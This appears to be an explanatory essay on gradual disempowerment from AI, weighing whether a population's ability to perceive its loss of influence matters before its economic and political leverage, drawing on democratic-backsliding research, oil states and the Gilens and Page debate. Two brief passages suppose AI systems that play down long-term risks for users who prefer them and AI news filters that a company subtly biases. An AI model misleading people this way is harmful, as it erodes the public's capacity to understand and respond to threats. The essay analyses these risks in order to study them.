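# Collective epistemic capacity as the upstream leverage point against disempowerment

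## What gradual disempowerment is and what it takes to respond to it

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the idea in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, which they first circulated in January 2025 and published in a later version that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Most earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk dealt with deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, or with AI systems that deceive their developers and then abruptly seize control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that could happen without either. By October 2026 the idea had reached general news audiences through CBS News' *The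 AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, in which one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem".

If people lose power slowly, they have time to respond, at least in principle. Researchers disagree about what would have to be protected first to use that time, and one answer is people's ability to see what is happening to them.

### Why large systems have served people so far

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, cultures and states now satisfy human preferences tolerably well, though they do not claim that these systems are just. Two things keep these systems roughly aligned with what people want. People steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people to run: firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and films need crews and audiences. This dependence gives people influence even where nobody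 votes, because a ruler who lets the peasants starve also loses the harvest and the army.

AI makes employers and states need people less. An employer who can buy the same work from a machine loses little when the staff walk out, and a state that can police its streets and raise revenue without most of its citizens has less reason to keep them content. Voting and consumer choice also weaken, though more slowly, because much of their power comes from people having wages to spend and labor to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could worsen faults these systems already have by pursuing the wrong goal more effectively. For example, a video feed that holds attention at the expense of sleep would get better at doing so.

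The dependence is less obvious in culture. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of mostly critical notes on the paper, endorses its argument that cultures could until now evolve only within limits that kept their members alive and productive, because a society whose beliefs ruined its workforce fell behind its rivals. Those limits no longer apply once machines do the work.

### How a loss in one domain spreads to the others

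Any of these losses might be bearable alone, but the thesis rests on the claim that they reinforce one another, because economic power shapes public narratives and political decisions, and cultural change in turn alters how people vote and spend.

Imagine a freight company that replaces its dispatchers, its clerks and most of its drivers with AI. Its wage bill falls and its profits rise. The people it lets go lose their income and their power to strike, since the trucks now run without them. The company spends part of the profit on advertising, sponsored research and AI-written commentary that presents automation as safe and inevitable. Public opposition weakens. Lawmakers hear less from angry voters and more from the company's lobbyists, and they pass a law limiting its liability when an automated truck kills someone. This makes automation even cheaper, competitors follow, and more money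 flows to owners who want more laws like it. The government also collects less tax from wages and more from corporate profits, so officials have slightly less reason to care about the former drivers' welfare.

Nobody in this story sets out to disempower anyone. The outcome also depends on every step happening. For example, the drivers could organize before the law passes, or the advertising could fail.

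*Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper on AI and culture, argues that the loop starts in culture rather than the economy, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. On this account, a distorted culture produces distorted politics, which produces bad economic regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. If the loop does start in culture, protecting what people read and believe gets close to the source of the problem, but wages and ownership look like better places to start if it begins in the economy. The paper points to social media recommendation algorithms as proof that the process has begun, saying that they have radicalized political discourse, shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions. It supports these large claims with one citation from 2014, which is too little to show where the loop starts.

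*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilization could fail, allows that people might remain numerous and prosperous while losing any meaningful say over where civilization goes. Parliaments could still meet. The analysis counts the loss as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and all realistic means of ever restoring it. A society might meet the first condition but not the second, as an occupied country often does. Responding to gradual disempowerment is entirely about keeping the second condition from being met.

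### Would people just let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume each loss makes the next more likely while people look on. Real societies, he argues, also produce feedback that slows or reverses change, because people interpret what is happening to them, form groups and fight back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm laborers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023, partly over the use of AI. The workers AI now displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than weavers were. Because institutions differ, Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge, whereas Kulveit and colleagues foresee a global outcome.

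He goes further, arguing that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social rupture strong enough to redirect the technology before it arrives. He calls this a "social singularity".

Jedlička's criticism shows that a smooth decline into disempowerment is not the only possible path, and probably not the most likely one, but not that the people who resist would win. He acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest erupted. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to contain a revolt, an assumption that Jedlička notes without refuting.

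Jedlička's account also gives perception a larger role than theirs does. People resist based on how they interpret events, and their interpretations can be wrong. He observes that when a company lays people off, whom the public blames matters more politically than whether AI was the cause. A population could therefore put great effort into mobilizing against the wrong target.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different doubt, about who would lose power. Suppose that AI systems reliably do what their owners want. Human wages vanish, but income from capital still goes to the humans who own it, and governments could tax what the machines earn. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to avoid losing control, and truthful AI advisers to warn them. So the likely result is extreme concentration of power in a small group. The notes put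 the disempowerment of all humans, with AI reliably under control, at about a tenth as likely as that outcome or as a catastrophe caused by AI with goals of its own. This figure is a guess from self-described rough notes, but the reasoning behind it is sound as far as it goes. Most people could still lose influence, though, and the notes accept that this could happen without elites seizing anything, if they simply let markets and culture take their course.

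Another question in the notes is why anyone should work on the problem now. Unlike a coup, a gradual threat gives people time to understand it as it unfolds and to respond better than they could today, with help from powerful AI. That would be a good reason to wait if we could be sure that people would still be able to respond later.

### Threats that weaken the response to them

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes how a threat can reduce the capacity to respond to it. Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote the essay with Raymond Douglas (credited as Raymond D), the second author of the disempowerment paper. A disempowerment spiral is a feedback loop in which an ongoing threat makes a person or group less able to respond to it, which leaves them more exposed to the threat. The essay's main example is a city that falls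 under the control of organized crime. The gang can take control without open battle by frightening witnesses, bribing police officers and building a reputation that keeps its opponents quiet, and each success makes the next one easier. The idea offers an explanation for why people might not stop a slow catastrophe even once things got bad enough.

The essay divides the capacity to respond into three parts. *Reasoning capacity* is the ability to notice a threat and work out what would help. Infiltrators who tamper with an intelligence service's files erode it, because the service keeps working but reaches the wrong conclusions. *Coordination capacity* is the ability of people who see a threat to act together against it. Political polarization erodes it by destroying trust between groups that need to cooperate. *Implementation capacity* is the means to carry out a response: votes that count,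 labor that someone needs, money, law, and force. A cult erodes it by persuading members to become financially dependent, so that even those who want to leave cannot afford to.

AI could weaken all three. The freight company's drivers lost implementation capacity when their strike stopped mattering. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how reasoning capacity could decline. Because people are slower than machines, institutions delegate more to the machines. Human skills then atrophy from disuse, until people can no longer contest the decisions they have handed over. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, in trying to make the best case for the thesis, describes a scenario in which most people come to prefer AI systems that play down the long-term risks and dismiss those who use more truthful ones. Reasoning capacity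 then shrinks because customers do not want it, even though nobody hides the facts.

The three parts can fail separately. A city may know who runs a gang but have no honest police to arrest him, or it may have honest police but no witness willing to talk. The parts can also fail together, for example if telecommunications went down. In most of the cases that Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt considered, the damage also weakened the response to other threats. HIV, for example, usually kills by disabling the immune system, so that infections a healthy person would recover from become fatal. A society that had lost its capacity to respond to AI might likewise no longer be able to handle a pandemic or a financial crisis.

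Early in a spiral, the people under threat can still recover. At some stage they pass a *critical threshold*, after which they can no longer reverse their loss of power by themselves. This happens well before the final harm, because the threshold depends on how much power people have left relative to how much they would need, and the amount they would need keeps growing. In an invented example, a society starts with 100 units of response capacity and loses 5 a year, while containing the threat takes 20 units at first and 10 more each year. After five years and four months, the threat begins to require more capacity than the society has. The society still has about 73 units at that point, and at the same rate of loss it would not reach zero until year 20. For most of the intervening time, people would correctly feel that they had plenty of power left, even though it was no longer enough to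 contain the threat.

In a real spiral, the losses would probably accelerate, so the point after which a response is no longer possible would come sooner. People usually can't tell when that point has passed, and proposals for disempowerment indices are partly an attempt to get some warning. This weakens the argument for waiting, because a response is possible only early on, when the evidence is thinnest.

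*Disempowerment spirals* argues mostly by analogy, from cults, diseases and failing companies to humanity as a whole, and admits that it has no tight argument that most existential risks would take this form. The best objection, in the paper's view, is that humanity may never have been empowered enough to see large dangers coming or to coordinate against them. The paper considers this overstated, but if it were true, it would make matters worse, since a society that begins with 60 units in the example above crosses the line in under three years.

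### Collective epistemic capacity

Collective epistemic capacity is a population's ability to notice what is happening to it, understand why, and communicate this widely enough to act on it. ("Epistemic" means related to knowledge.) It is close to what people in the field call "epistemics". An interviewer for 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice on global problems, described epistemics as the ability to make sense of things, predict what might come next and react appropriately.

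Collective epistemic capacity covers all of reasoning capacity, which consists of noticing and understanding. It also covers some of coordination capacity, because people cannot act together against a threat unless they have told one another about it, and often each of them also needs to know that the others have seen it. But somebody also has to call a meeting, settle on a demand and keep the group together when its opponents offer half its members a private deal, and a perfectly informed population might do none of this. Collective epistemic capacity does not cover implementation capacity, since a driver who understands exactly how automation took away his bargaining power does not regain it by understanding.

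The disagreement starts at this boundary, and there are three positions. The first is that perception comes before power, because people who cannot see a loss will not vote, strike or legislate against it. On this view, collective epistemic capacity is an upstream leverage point, meaning that improving it makes later remedies possible or much more effective. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (Hadshar, 2026) argues along these lines. The second position is that power comes before perception, because informed people are often powerless, as the citizens of states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes have frequently been. Its supporters think the urgent task is to secure the power people have through votes, labor, money and law while they still have it. The third position is that neither can come first, because people learn what is happening to them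 largely by organizing to change it. Its supporters would build knowledge and organization together.

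## The case that perceiving the loss comes first

People who put perception first do not have to believe that awareness matters more than votes, wages or laws. They are making a claim about order, which has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every remedy needs support. A tax on AI profits, or a rule that reserves certain decisions for humans, will exist only if enough people with some power want it and defend it.
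2. People support a remedy only if they perceive the loss it addresses and roughly understand the cause.
3. A gradual loss is hard to perceive, because no single step looks like the moment to object.
4. The loss also damages perception, so people get worse at noticing just as there is more to notice.
5. Society should therefore protect perception early, while people can still tell that it needs protecting.

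The first two premises need only a small qualification. Governments sometimes fix problems that most voters never hear about, as when a central bank quietly rescues a failing lender. Somebody still has to notice the problem, so "people" in the second premise means whoever is in a position to act, which may be a few officials rather than a whole electorate.

Democratic backsliding, in which elected leaders weaken a democracy from within, provides good evidence for the third premise. It is probably the closest historical parallel to a slow loss of influence. Riedl, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, compare 15 countries and find that the most common route runs through the legislature, where a disciplined ruling party passes laws that weaken courts, regulators and civil society. Ordinary citizens may struggle to recognize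 what is happening because the early steps are things like new party bylaws, or long bills that mix useful measures with damaging ones. Opposition parties are often unsure too, which delays the coalitions that might stop the process. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2019), slow erosion can lull observers until it is too late. By its count, 60 of the 75 democracies that went into decline became autocracies. It also found that the typical decline since 1994 had been less than half as deep as earlier ones, so slower erosion has at least been milder so far.

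People do respond when the loss is obvious. *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding* (2025) reports that widespread attacks on civil liberties are the most likely to mobilize mass protest.

The fourth premise is mostly a forecast. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, gave several reasons to expect the damage. Technology may change too fast for human minds to follow. The richest organizations may have far better AI tools for understanding events than anyone else, and some of them may deliberately confuse the public. She also expects people to depend on AI systems to filter the news, because nobody will be able to keep up otherwise, and a company could subtly bias those filters. Her interviewer objected that most people still get their news from mainstream outlets they trust and are hard to persuade of falsehoods. Hadshar agreed that things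 might turn out fine, and that AI will also improve fact-checking. She claims only that the bad outcome is possible and would be very harmful. She thinks this risk matters more if AI advances slowly, because gaining power by shaping what people know takes time. If so, the worry applies more to gradual disempowerment than to a sudden coup.

Even if all four premises are true, they do not show that perception comes *first*, since a society can need several things at once. To come first, perception must also fail early and be hard to win back. In *New 80k problem profile*, a December 2025 post introducing her article on extreme power concentration, Hadshar suggests that this is the case, writing that if people lose the ability to make sense of events, "we're probably going to lose all of the other games, too". She adds that she found surprisingly little analysis of how this could happen or how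 to stop it, so the argument for putting perception first depends on its least studied step.

### Hadshar's optimistic case

Hadshar set out the practical side of the argument in April 2026, in a note she wrote in half an hour. She was answering people who doubted the value of epistemic interventions, meaning deliberate attempts to improve what people know, how they judge sources or what they know about each other's views. She says in a footnote that she is deliberately making the "bull case" and expects others to make the opposite one, so the note is not her overall verdict. The note is about power concentrating in the hands of a few people, whereas gradual disempowerment could leave no humans in charge. She told 80,000 Hours that the two problems overlap heavily, and that more transparency about AI companies and better tools for understanding events would help with both.

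She expects control of information to matter again because it has played a significant part in democratic backsliding and in coups, where soldiers tend to side with whoever seems to be winning. She thinks AI will make it matter more. AI makes it possible for people to understand the world better than they could before, and she expects both good and bad understanding to reinforce themselves more strongly. For instance, readers who can identify reliable sources reward them, which gives those sources more money for reporting.

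Next, she asks which of the routes to concentrated power described by Riedl and colleagues would remain open if everyone correctly understood their own interests.

| Route | How it works | Hadshar's examples | Would public understanding block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative capture | A strong ruling party passes laws that weaken other institutions | India, Turkey, Hungary | Usually, because the party needs a legislative majority |
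| Plebiscitary override | A popular leader bypasses the legislature through a referendum | Venezuela | Usually, because the leader needs a majority of voters |
| Executive power grab | The executive shuts down or ignores other branches | Tunisia, Brazil | Not if the executive is strong enough to ignore its unpopularity |
| Elite collusion | Powerful groups share control and shut citizens out | Indonesia, Guatemala | Not by itself |

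Hadshar concedes the last two rows, and adds that understanding would not stop a majority that really does benefit from the concentration of power. She asks why people would have failed to foresee the executive's fait accompli and coordinate against it. This is a fair question, but she assumes that people who foresee a danger can also organize against it. She also said in the interview that once AI has taken over most jobs and the military, people can no longer strike or revolt effectively, however clearly they see their situation.

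The first two rows are less secure than they look. *A Long Battle* (2025), a study of Turkey, finds that the ruling party won its legislative majorities partly through disinformation, but also through its record of performance, favors traded for votes, polarization and a playing field tilted against its rivals. A voter whose cousin got a job through the party may understand his own interests well. *State of the world 2021* (2022), a review of democracy around the world, reports that in highly polarized countries a significant fraction of voters will support a candidate who violates democratic principles if he champions their party or interests. Hadshar could answer that such voters misjudge their long-run losses, and some surely do, but better information will not change the votes of those who have weighed the loss and accepted it.

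Hadshar next argues that courts and legislatures respond to public opinion. Congress would be much more likely to vote itself more money if everyone could see that this was in their interest, and judges would be more likely to stand up to an executive action if everyone could see that it was a bid for power. Riedl and colleagues offer some support for this, observing that protests may give legislators and judges the courage to check a leader. But they also describe how a captured legislature often makes it possible to neutralize the courts, which leaves few independent legislators or judges for protests to encourage.

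Universal understanding is a very demanding condition, and Hadshar argues that it probably isn't necessary. Some tools, such as those that trace where a claim came from, help society most when many people use and trust them. But investigative journalists with better tools could expose an abuse even if nobody else had those tools, and a few better-advised decision-makers could change what a government does. In the interview, she said journalists and the Supreme Court may be more important checks than the public as a whole.

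This is the most practical part of the case, because reaching a few thousand people is much easier than reaching a whole population. But if influential people get excellent forecasting tools and the public does not, the result is the gap in understanding that Hadshar warns about elsewhere. She acknowledges in her note that forecasting tools could serve bad ends as well as good.

She also argues that epistemic interventions are unusually tractable because people can build them without waiting for legislation, although getting others to adopt them is hard. This seems right. Her final argument is that these interventions are roughly independent of other safeguards. Most proposals for preventing concentrated power rely on government or on AI companies' policies, and both could fail if the political climate stays unfavorable. But the interventions are only partly independent, since many of the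 tools would run on models built by the same few companies, and a government hostile to AI regulation might also be hostile to the journalists who use these tools.

### What erodes first when democracies decline

Hadshar credits Boese and colleagues with finding that free speech and the independence of civil society are "usually the first things to go". This historical claim needs checking because it sets the starting expectation for the rest of her argument. She may mean *State of the world 2021*, which Vanessa Boese wrote with colleagues, using expert ratings from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem). Between 2011 and 2021, repression of civil society organizations worsened in 44 countries, more than almost any other aspect of democracy, and government censorship of the media was the second most common decline. These figures count the countries where each aspect declined, so they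 don't show which aspect declined first.

In *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (2022), Sato, Lundstedt, Boese and colleagues followed 31 indicators through 69 episodes between 1900 and 2021 in which a democracy declined. They compared the indicators in pairs. If court independence, for example, was rated lower than fair elections at more than half of the stages observed, they inferred that the courts had declined first. The courts, legislatures and other bodies that check the executive generally declined first, followed by the media and civil society, and then elections. Sato and colleagues had expected the media and civil society to decline first. *How Autocratization Unfolds*, a later version covering 63 episodes up to 2022, finds the same general order.

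In countries with long democratic experience, censorship and the repression of civil society tended to come earlier, which is the pattern Hadshar describes. Demo Finland's *Democracy is under threat as autocratization accelerates*, summarizing a V-Dem report, reports that governments in most of the states with the worst declines also moved against the media, universities and civil society first. But *The sequencing of academic freedom violations during democratic erosion* (2026) places attacks on universities later in Hungary and Poland. Sato and colleagues also found that since 1994, courts and elections have tended to deteriorate earlier than before, and the media later.

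Hadshar herself mentions the work of Sato and colleagues as one of two accounts that give a different order. Attacks on information are clearly common and often come early, but "usually the first" is too strong outside long-established democracies.

All of this relies on expert judgment. FREE Policy Briefs describes research that found no global decline in democracy on objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and suggested that pessimism may have biased the experts. General pessimism would distort the estimated amount of decline more than the order in which institutions declined, unless experts were more pessimistic about some institutions than others.

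The order of attack may show which institutions are weakest rather than which matter most, so its support for the perception-first position is uncertain. Sato and colleagues suggest that leaders in solid democracies begin with journalists and civil society because these are easier targets than well-established courts. Declines that ended in the breakdown of democracy began more often than other declines with the loss of legislative oversight, legislative investigations or independent election administration. Only seven of the 69 democracies escaped breakdown, so this comparison is weak evidence. Oversight and investigations also help the public find out what its government is doing, so they are hard to count purely as matters of power.

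The usual order is a particular problem for Hadshar's argument about courts and legislatures. If these institutions weaken first, they may no longer be able to respond by the time public opinion has formed. The public would have to see the danger very early, which is a reason to protect perception, but also the courts.

### Power that keeps grievances from forming

The idea that people may fail to notice their own loss of power long predates the debate about AI. The political theorist Steven Lukes developed it in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) and explained it again on the podcast Democracy in Question?, in the episode *When and how is power visible in politics?* (2021). He distinguishes three dimensions of power. The first is winning open conflicts, which an observer can measure by counting who wins. The second is controlling which issues come up for decision. The third is shaping what people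 believe and want, so that they never form the grievances they would otherwise have.

All three dimensions could appear in the case of the freight company that replaced its drivers with AI. The company uses the first if its lobbyists defeat the drivers in a vote on liability for automated trucks, and the second if it keeps the bill from ever coming to a vote. The third operates if the drivers conclude, after years of sponsored commentary, that they lost their jobs because they failed to retrain. They then have no complaint to bring to a legislator, and a researcher who studied only open conflicts would miss this form of power.

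Lukes says that power is "at its most effective when it's least visible". He thinks that people often exercise power in routine and unconsidered ways, and that digital media can distract people from things they would otherwise care about. His account therefore fits gradual disempowerment, which nobody has to plan. It also explains why the second premise matters so much, since people who have no grievance will not demand a remedy.

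The obvious objection is that this is condescending, because somebody has to decide what people's real interests are before saying they have failed to see them. Lukes says this part of his book has given him more trouble than any other. He usually answers by asking whether his critics really believe that nobody is ever misled, but he admits that identifying such cases and justifying the claim is very difficult. Hadshar's thought experiment has the same difficulty, because someone would have to judge whether everyone "correctly" understood their own interests. The claim is easier to defend when people lack a specific fact. If the drivers would have objected on learning who paid for the commentary, we can say the commentary misled them without claiming to know what a good life for a driver is.

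Lukes also describes a case that counts against the idea that perception leads to power. When he visited Eastern Europe in the 1970s and 1980s, he found almost no believers in communism. In Czechoslovakia, everybody could see how power worked, but they lacked a way to change their situation and complied because they had to get by.

### Had public judgment already declined before AI?

The argument so far assumes that public judgment was reasonably healthy before AI. A stronger variant holds that it had already declined, along with the institutions that depend on it, and that this decline is helping AI to spread faster and with less scrutiny. In *Policy myopia*, Sahoo describes the reverse, in which delegation to machines leads to the loss of human skill. Both could be true. But if the stronger variant is right, people have less time to respond than most models of gradual disempowerment suggest,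 just as the invented society had less time when it began with 60 units of response capacity instead of 100.

The best evidence for it comes from tests of adult literacy. The US National Center for Education Statistics reported in 2024 that the share of American adults at or below the lowest proficiency level rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. That should worry anyone who wants voters to follow a complicated public debate. But the tests measure how well people understand and use written text. Reading well doesn't prevent someone from being badly wrong about politics, and a poor reader may understand very well why the local plant closed. The share of adults at the higher levels also stayed fairly stable while the share in the middle shrank. If Hadshar is right that a few well-placed people can be enough, the decline was among the people whose reading matters least to her argument, though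 it would still hurt any effort that depends on the whole electorate.

The evidence about the media is weaker. In 1987 American regulators repealed the Fairness Doctrine, which had required broadcasters to present contrasting views on public issues, and a 1996 law loosened the limits on how many stations one company could own. Partisan programming became more profitable and ownership more concentrated. These changes affected the supply of news, but they do not show that people came to understand public affairs less well. The fall in literacy does not show this either, since it was recorded three decades after the repeal. People also gained access to far more information over the same period, and Lukes thinks digital media have both informed and distracted the public.

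Supporters of the stronger variant sometimes cite the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that American policy tends to follow the wishes of economic elites. But that finding concerns who influences policy, not how well the public judges. Supporters also suggest that a public whose judgment has declined would have trouble noticing the decline. That may be true, but not noticing a decline can't count as evidence of one, because a public whose judgment had not declined wouldn't notice one either.

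If judgment did decline before AI, society would have to rebuild the ability it lost as well as protect what is left, which is a much harder task than the one Hadshar describes. Literacy scores are a poor way to find out whether judgment declined. Researchers would need decades of results from comparable groups of adults on the same kinds of tasks, such as telling a reliable source from an unreliable one or working out who gains from a proposed law.

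## The case that informed people can still be powerless

The Czechoslovaks whom Lukes met understood how their government worked and obeyed it anyway. People who see power as more fundamental than understanding worry that AI could make this situation widespread and permanent. They argue that governments and firms make concessions to people whose labor, taxes or obedience they need. Once AI removes that need, a population could understand every step of its own decline and still have nothing to bargain with.

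David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a coauthor of the disempowerment paper, said in an interview 80,000 Hours recorded in August 2025, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western governments have treated people well for two or three centuries mainly because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. He would worry less about a government of machines that still needed people than about a human dictator who didn't need them.

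### How people would lose their leverage

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) gives two reasons why powerful organizations look after ordinary people, both of which AI could weaken. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organization's hold on power by voting or revolting.

A government that lives on income tax earns more when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to pay for schools, courts and roads. If most of its revenue came from the profits of AI companies, it would get no return from educating a citizen. Drago and Laine suggest a sign that citizens have begun to lose leverage, which any finance ministry could check: AI's share of government revenue gets close to oil's share in oil-producing countries. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. By comparison, all corporate taxes made up 11.5%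 of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. The measure is crude, since Norway relies on oil and is still a well-run democracy.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that taxing AI companies and handing out the money would shift the problem rather than solve it, because people who live on state payments no longer fund the state, and the state gains economic leverage over them. Duvenaud also expects politics to turn bitter. If a government payment is everyone's only income, the only way to get richer is to campaign for a larger share, and millions of people would have the time to do it. Governments would then be tempted to restrict protest to keep functioning. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that this pressure would overwhelm a population that still had wealth and an interest in defending its rights. Duvenaud granted that leaders and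 citizens might see the danger and coordinate early enough to avoid it.

A government that recruits its soldiers and police from the population cannot treat people too badly, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated forces would weaken both checks, while better surveillance would let a state break up protests before they grew. Duvenaud adds that if someone declares himself president on the radio today, people can phone a soldier they know and ask whether it is true. If a handful of administrators controlled a robot army, nobody could tell who was in charge without a show of force.

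Strikes and blockades work only if someone needs the work that stops. In Canada, truckers who objected to a vaccine requirement drove to the capital and honked for weeks. Duvenaud says that in the future nobody will have big trucks. He also suspects that Canada ended its COVID lockdowns sooner than health officials wanted because the economy needed people back at work. This is thin evidence, since many voters also hated the lockdowns, but it illustrates how the need for people's labor protects them even when they don't organize or know they have leverage. If that need disappears, they will have to defend themselves deliberately, with fewer means of doing so.

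Duvenaud's biggest reason for hope is AI advisers that are truly loyal to their users, but he gives two reasons why the understanding they provide might not make up for people's lost leverage. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate against it, as they did before the First World War. And a government is unlikely to let its citizens use AI systems that are very good at organizing protests against it. He expects officials to have systems that do whatever they ask, and everyone else to have restricted civilian versions.

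### Oil states as a preview

Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if it lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of on taxes from its citizens. Such countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty than their peers, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that AI will bring a stronger version, the "intelligence curse", in which powerful organizations lose their reasons to invest in people. Oil's owners have some reason to develop the rest of the economy because oil eventually runs out, and they need people to work the wells, but neither limit would apply to advanced AI and robotics.

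Their best evidence is a comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor in the 1970s. Each then spent decades under a single autocrat, and from 1995 to 2014 each earned just over $8,000 per person per year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

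The comparison counts against the simplest version of the power-first view, because neither ruler needed his people's taxes, yet Omanis did very well. Eibl and Hertog explain this by arguing that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Omanis had lost their leverage as taxpayers but could still threaten to revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI would remove that threat too, because surveillance would expose nearly every plot and cheap autonomous drones would defeat most uprisings. They add that a ruler who grants welfare under threat can withdraw it once the threat has passed.

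Norway avoided the resource curse in a different way. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden also mentions media that actively scrutinized how the system worked. Such scrutiny is part of collective epistemic capacity, so both sides can cite Norway as evidence.

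Oil states are good evidence that governments often neglect people they don't need. They are weaker evidence that *informed* people are powerless, because none of these comparisons measures what citizens knew. A parent in Equatorial Guinea could see firsthand that the clinic had no medicine, but it was harder to find out where the oil money had gone.

Drago and Laine conclude firmly that power comes first. They like the idea of AI tools that help people coordinate, but don't expect those tools, or institutions ready to use them, to arrive before the curse starts to take effect. They also think better institutions would be unstable once the incentives behind them were gone. So they would spread technologies that keep ordinary people economically useful. Their historical model is the change from bronze to iron. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron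 could arm a large share of the population, so power spread without anyone having to persuade the elite to share it.

### Do American voters already lack influence?

The evidence so far is forecast and analogy, but one famous study seems to show more directly that ordinary citizens of a rich democracy, with a free press and the vote, already have almost no influence over policy. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) used 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each change, Gilens had estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. He had also recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups.

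Two groups can want the same policy even if only one of them has any influence over it. Gilens and Page therefore used a single statistical model to estimate the separate effects of average citizens, affluent citizens (standing in for economic elites) and organized groups, holding the others constant. They concluded that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence, whereas average citizens and mass-membership groups had little or none. Earlier research had found that federal policy matched majority opinion about two-thirds of the time. Gilens and Page argued that this was largely coincidence, because average citizens got what they wanted when richer people wanted it too.

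Critics replied that the middle class and the affluent usually want the same policies. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found them on the same side of about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way only slightly more often, 53% of the time to 47%. The "elites" in the data were also not especially rich. By 2022, a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000, about as much as two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. *To Influence Policy You Have to Be More Than Rich* (Washington Monthly, 2016) argued that major donors and corporate lobbyists hold the real advantage.

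Gilens and Page answered the first point by distinguishing getting your way from having influence. People can get the policy they want simply because those with influence want it too. The original paper had already said that average citizens do not always lose. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, a response to the political scientist Peter Enns, Gilens argued that the overlap was also too small to leave middle-income Americans satisfied with what their government did. The 47% figure has another weakness, because a group that opposes a change wins whenever Congress does nothing, which is most of the time.

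Other critics attacked the statistics. Bashir (2015) used a simulation to question whether the model could separate two groups whose opinions were so alike. Gilens (2016) answered that the high correlation gave no reason to expect bias and that the simulation was flawed.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, makes a more damaging criticism. Gilens's earlier work had reached the same conclusion by looking only at policies where support among rich and poor differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns shows that this restriction can completely hide the influence of the poor. The invented numbers below illustrate how. They give the share of proposals that become law, assuming each filled cell has the same number of proposals.

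| Support among low-income people | Proposals the affluent like more | Proposals the poor like more | All proposals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | none | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 70% | none | 40% | 40% |

Proposals with more low-income support pass more often in each of the two middle columns, but support makes no difference in the last column. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, arises here because proposals that the affluent like more pass more often at any given level of support, for reasons that remain unclear. When Enns applied Gilens's method to 1,000 artificial datasets in which rich and poor had equal influence, the results showed strong influence for the rich and none for the poor, almost exactly as with the real data.

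Enns does not claim the opposite. When he simulated a government that listened to only one group, his corrected method wrongly indicated that it listened to both. Opinions at the 50th and 90th income percentiles correlate at 0.94, too closely to tell whose views matter. He also finds that the 2014 paper's model depends heavily on an unverifiable assumption about measurement error. When he treated the public as a single group, its opinions predicted policy about as well as the positions of business groups did.

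In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion very much. Gelman thought people had always understood "politicians listen to the rich" as a relative statement. Enns replied that much of the coverage took it literally, and that voters who believe they have no influence may stop trying to use it. They agreed that influence probably rises steeply between the 90th percentile and the very top.

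Enns is more convincing about these data. They cannot support the claim that average Americans have no influence, and they contain too little about the very rich to measure theirs. Even the original finding would have been poor evidence for the power-first position. Gilens and Page did not measure how well informed anyone was, so they could not compare informed citizens with uninformed ones. Trials of citizen monitoring come closer to doing that. Their data also cover years in which the American economy clearly needed its workers. If those workers had no say over policy, then being needed did not give them one. Duvenaud could answer that being needed got them decent treatment, which matters more than winning particular votes.

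### Dispersing power instead of perfecting judgment

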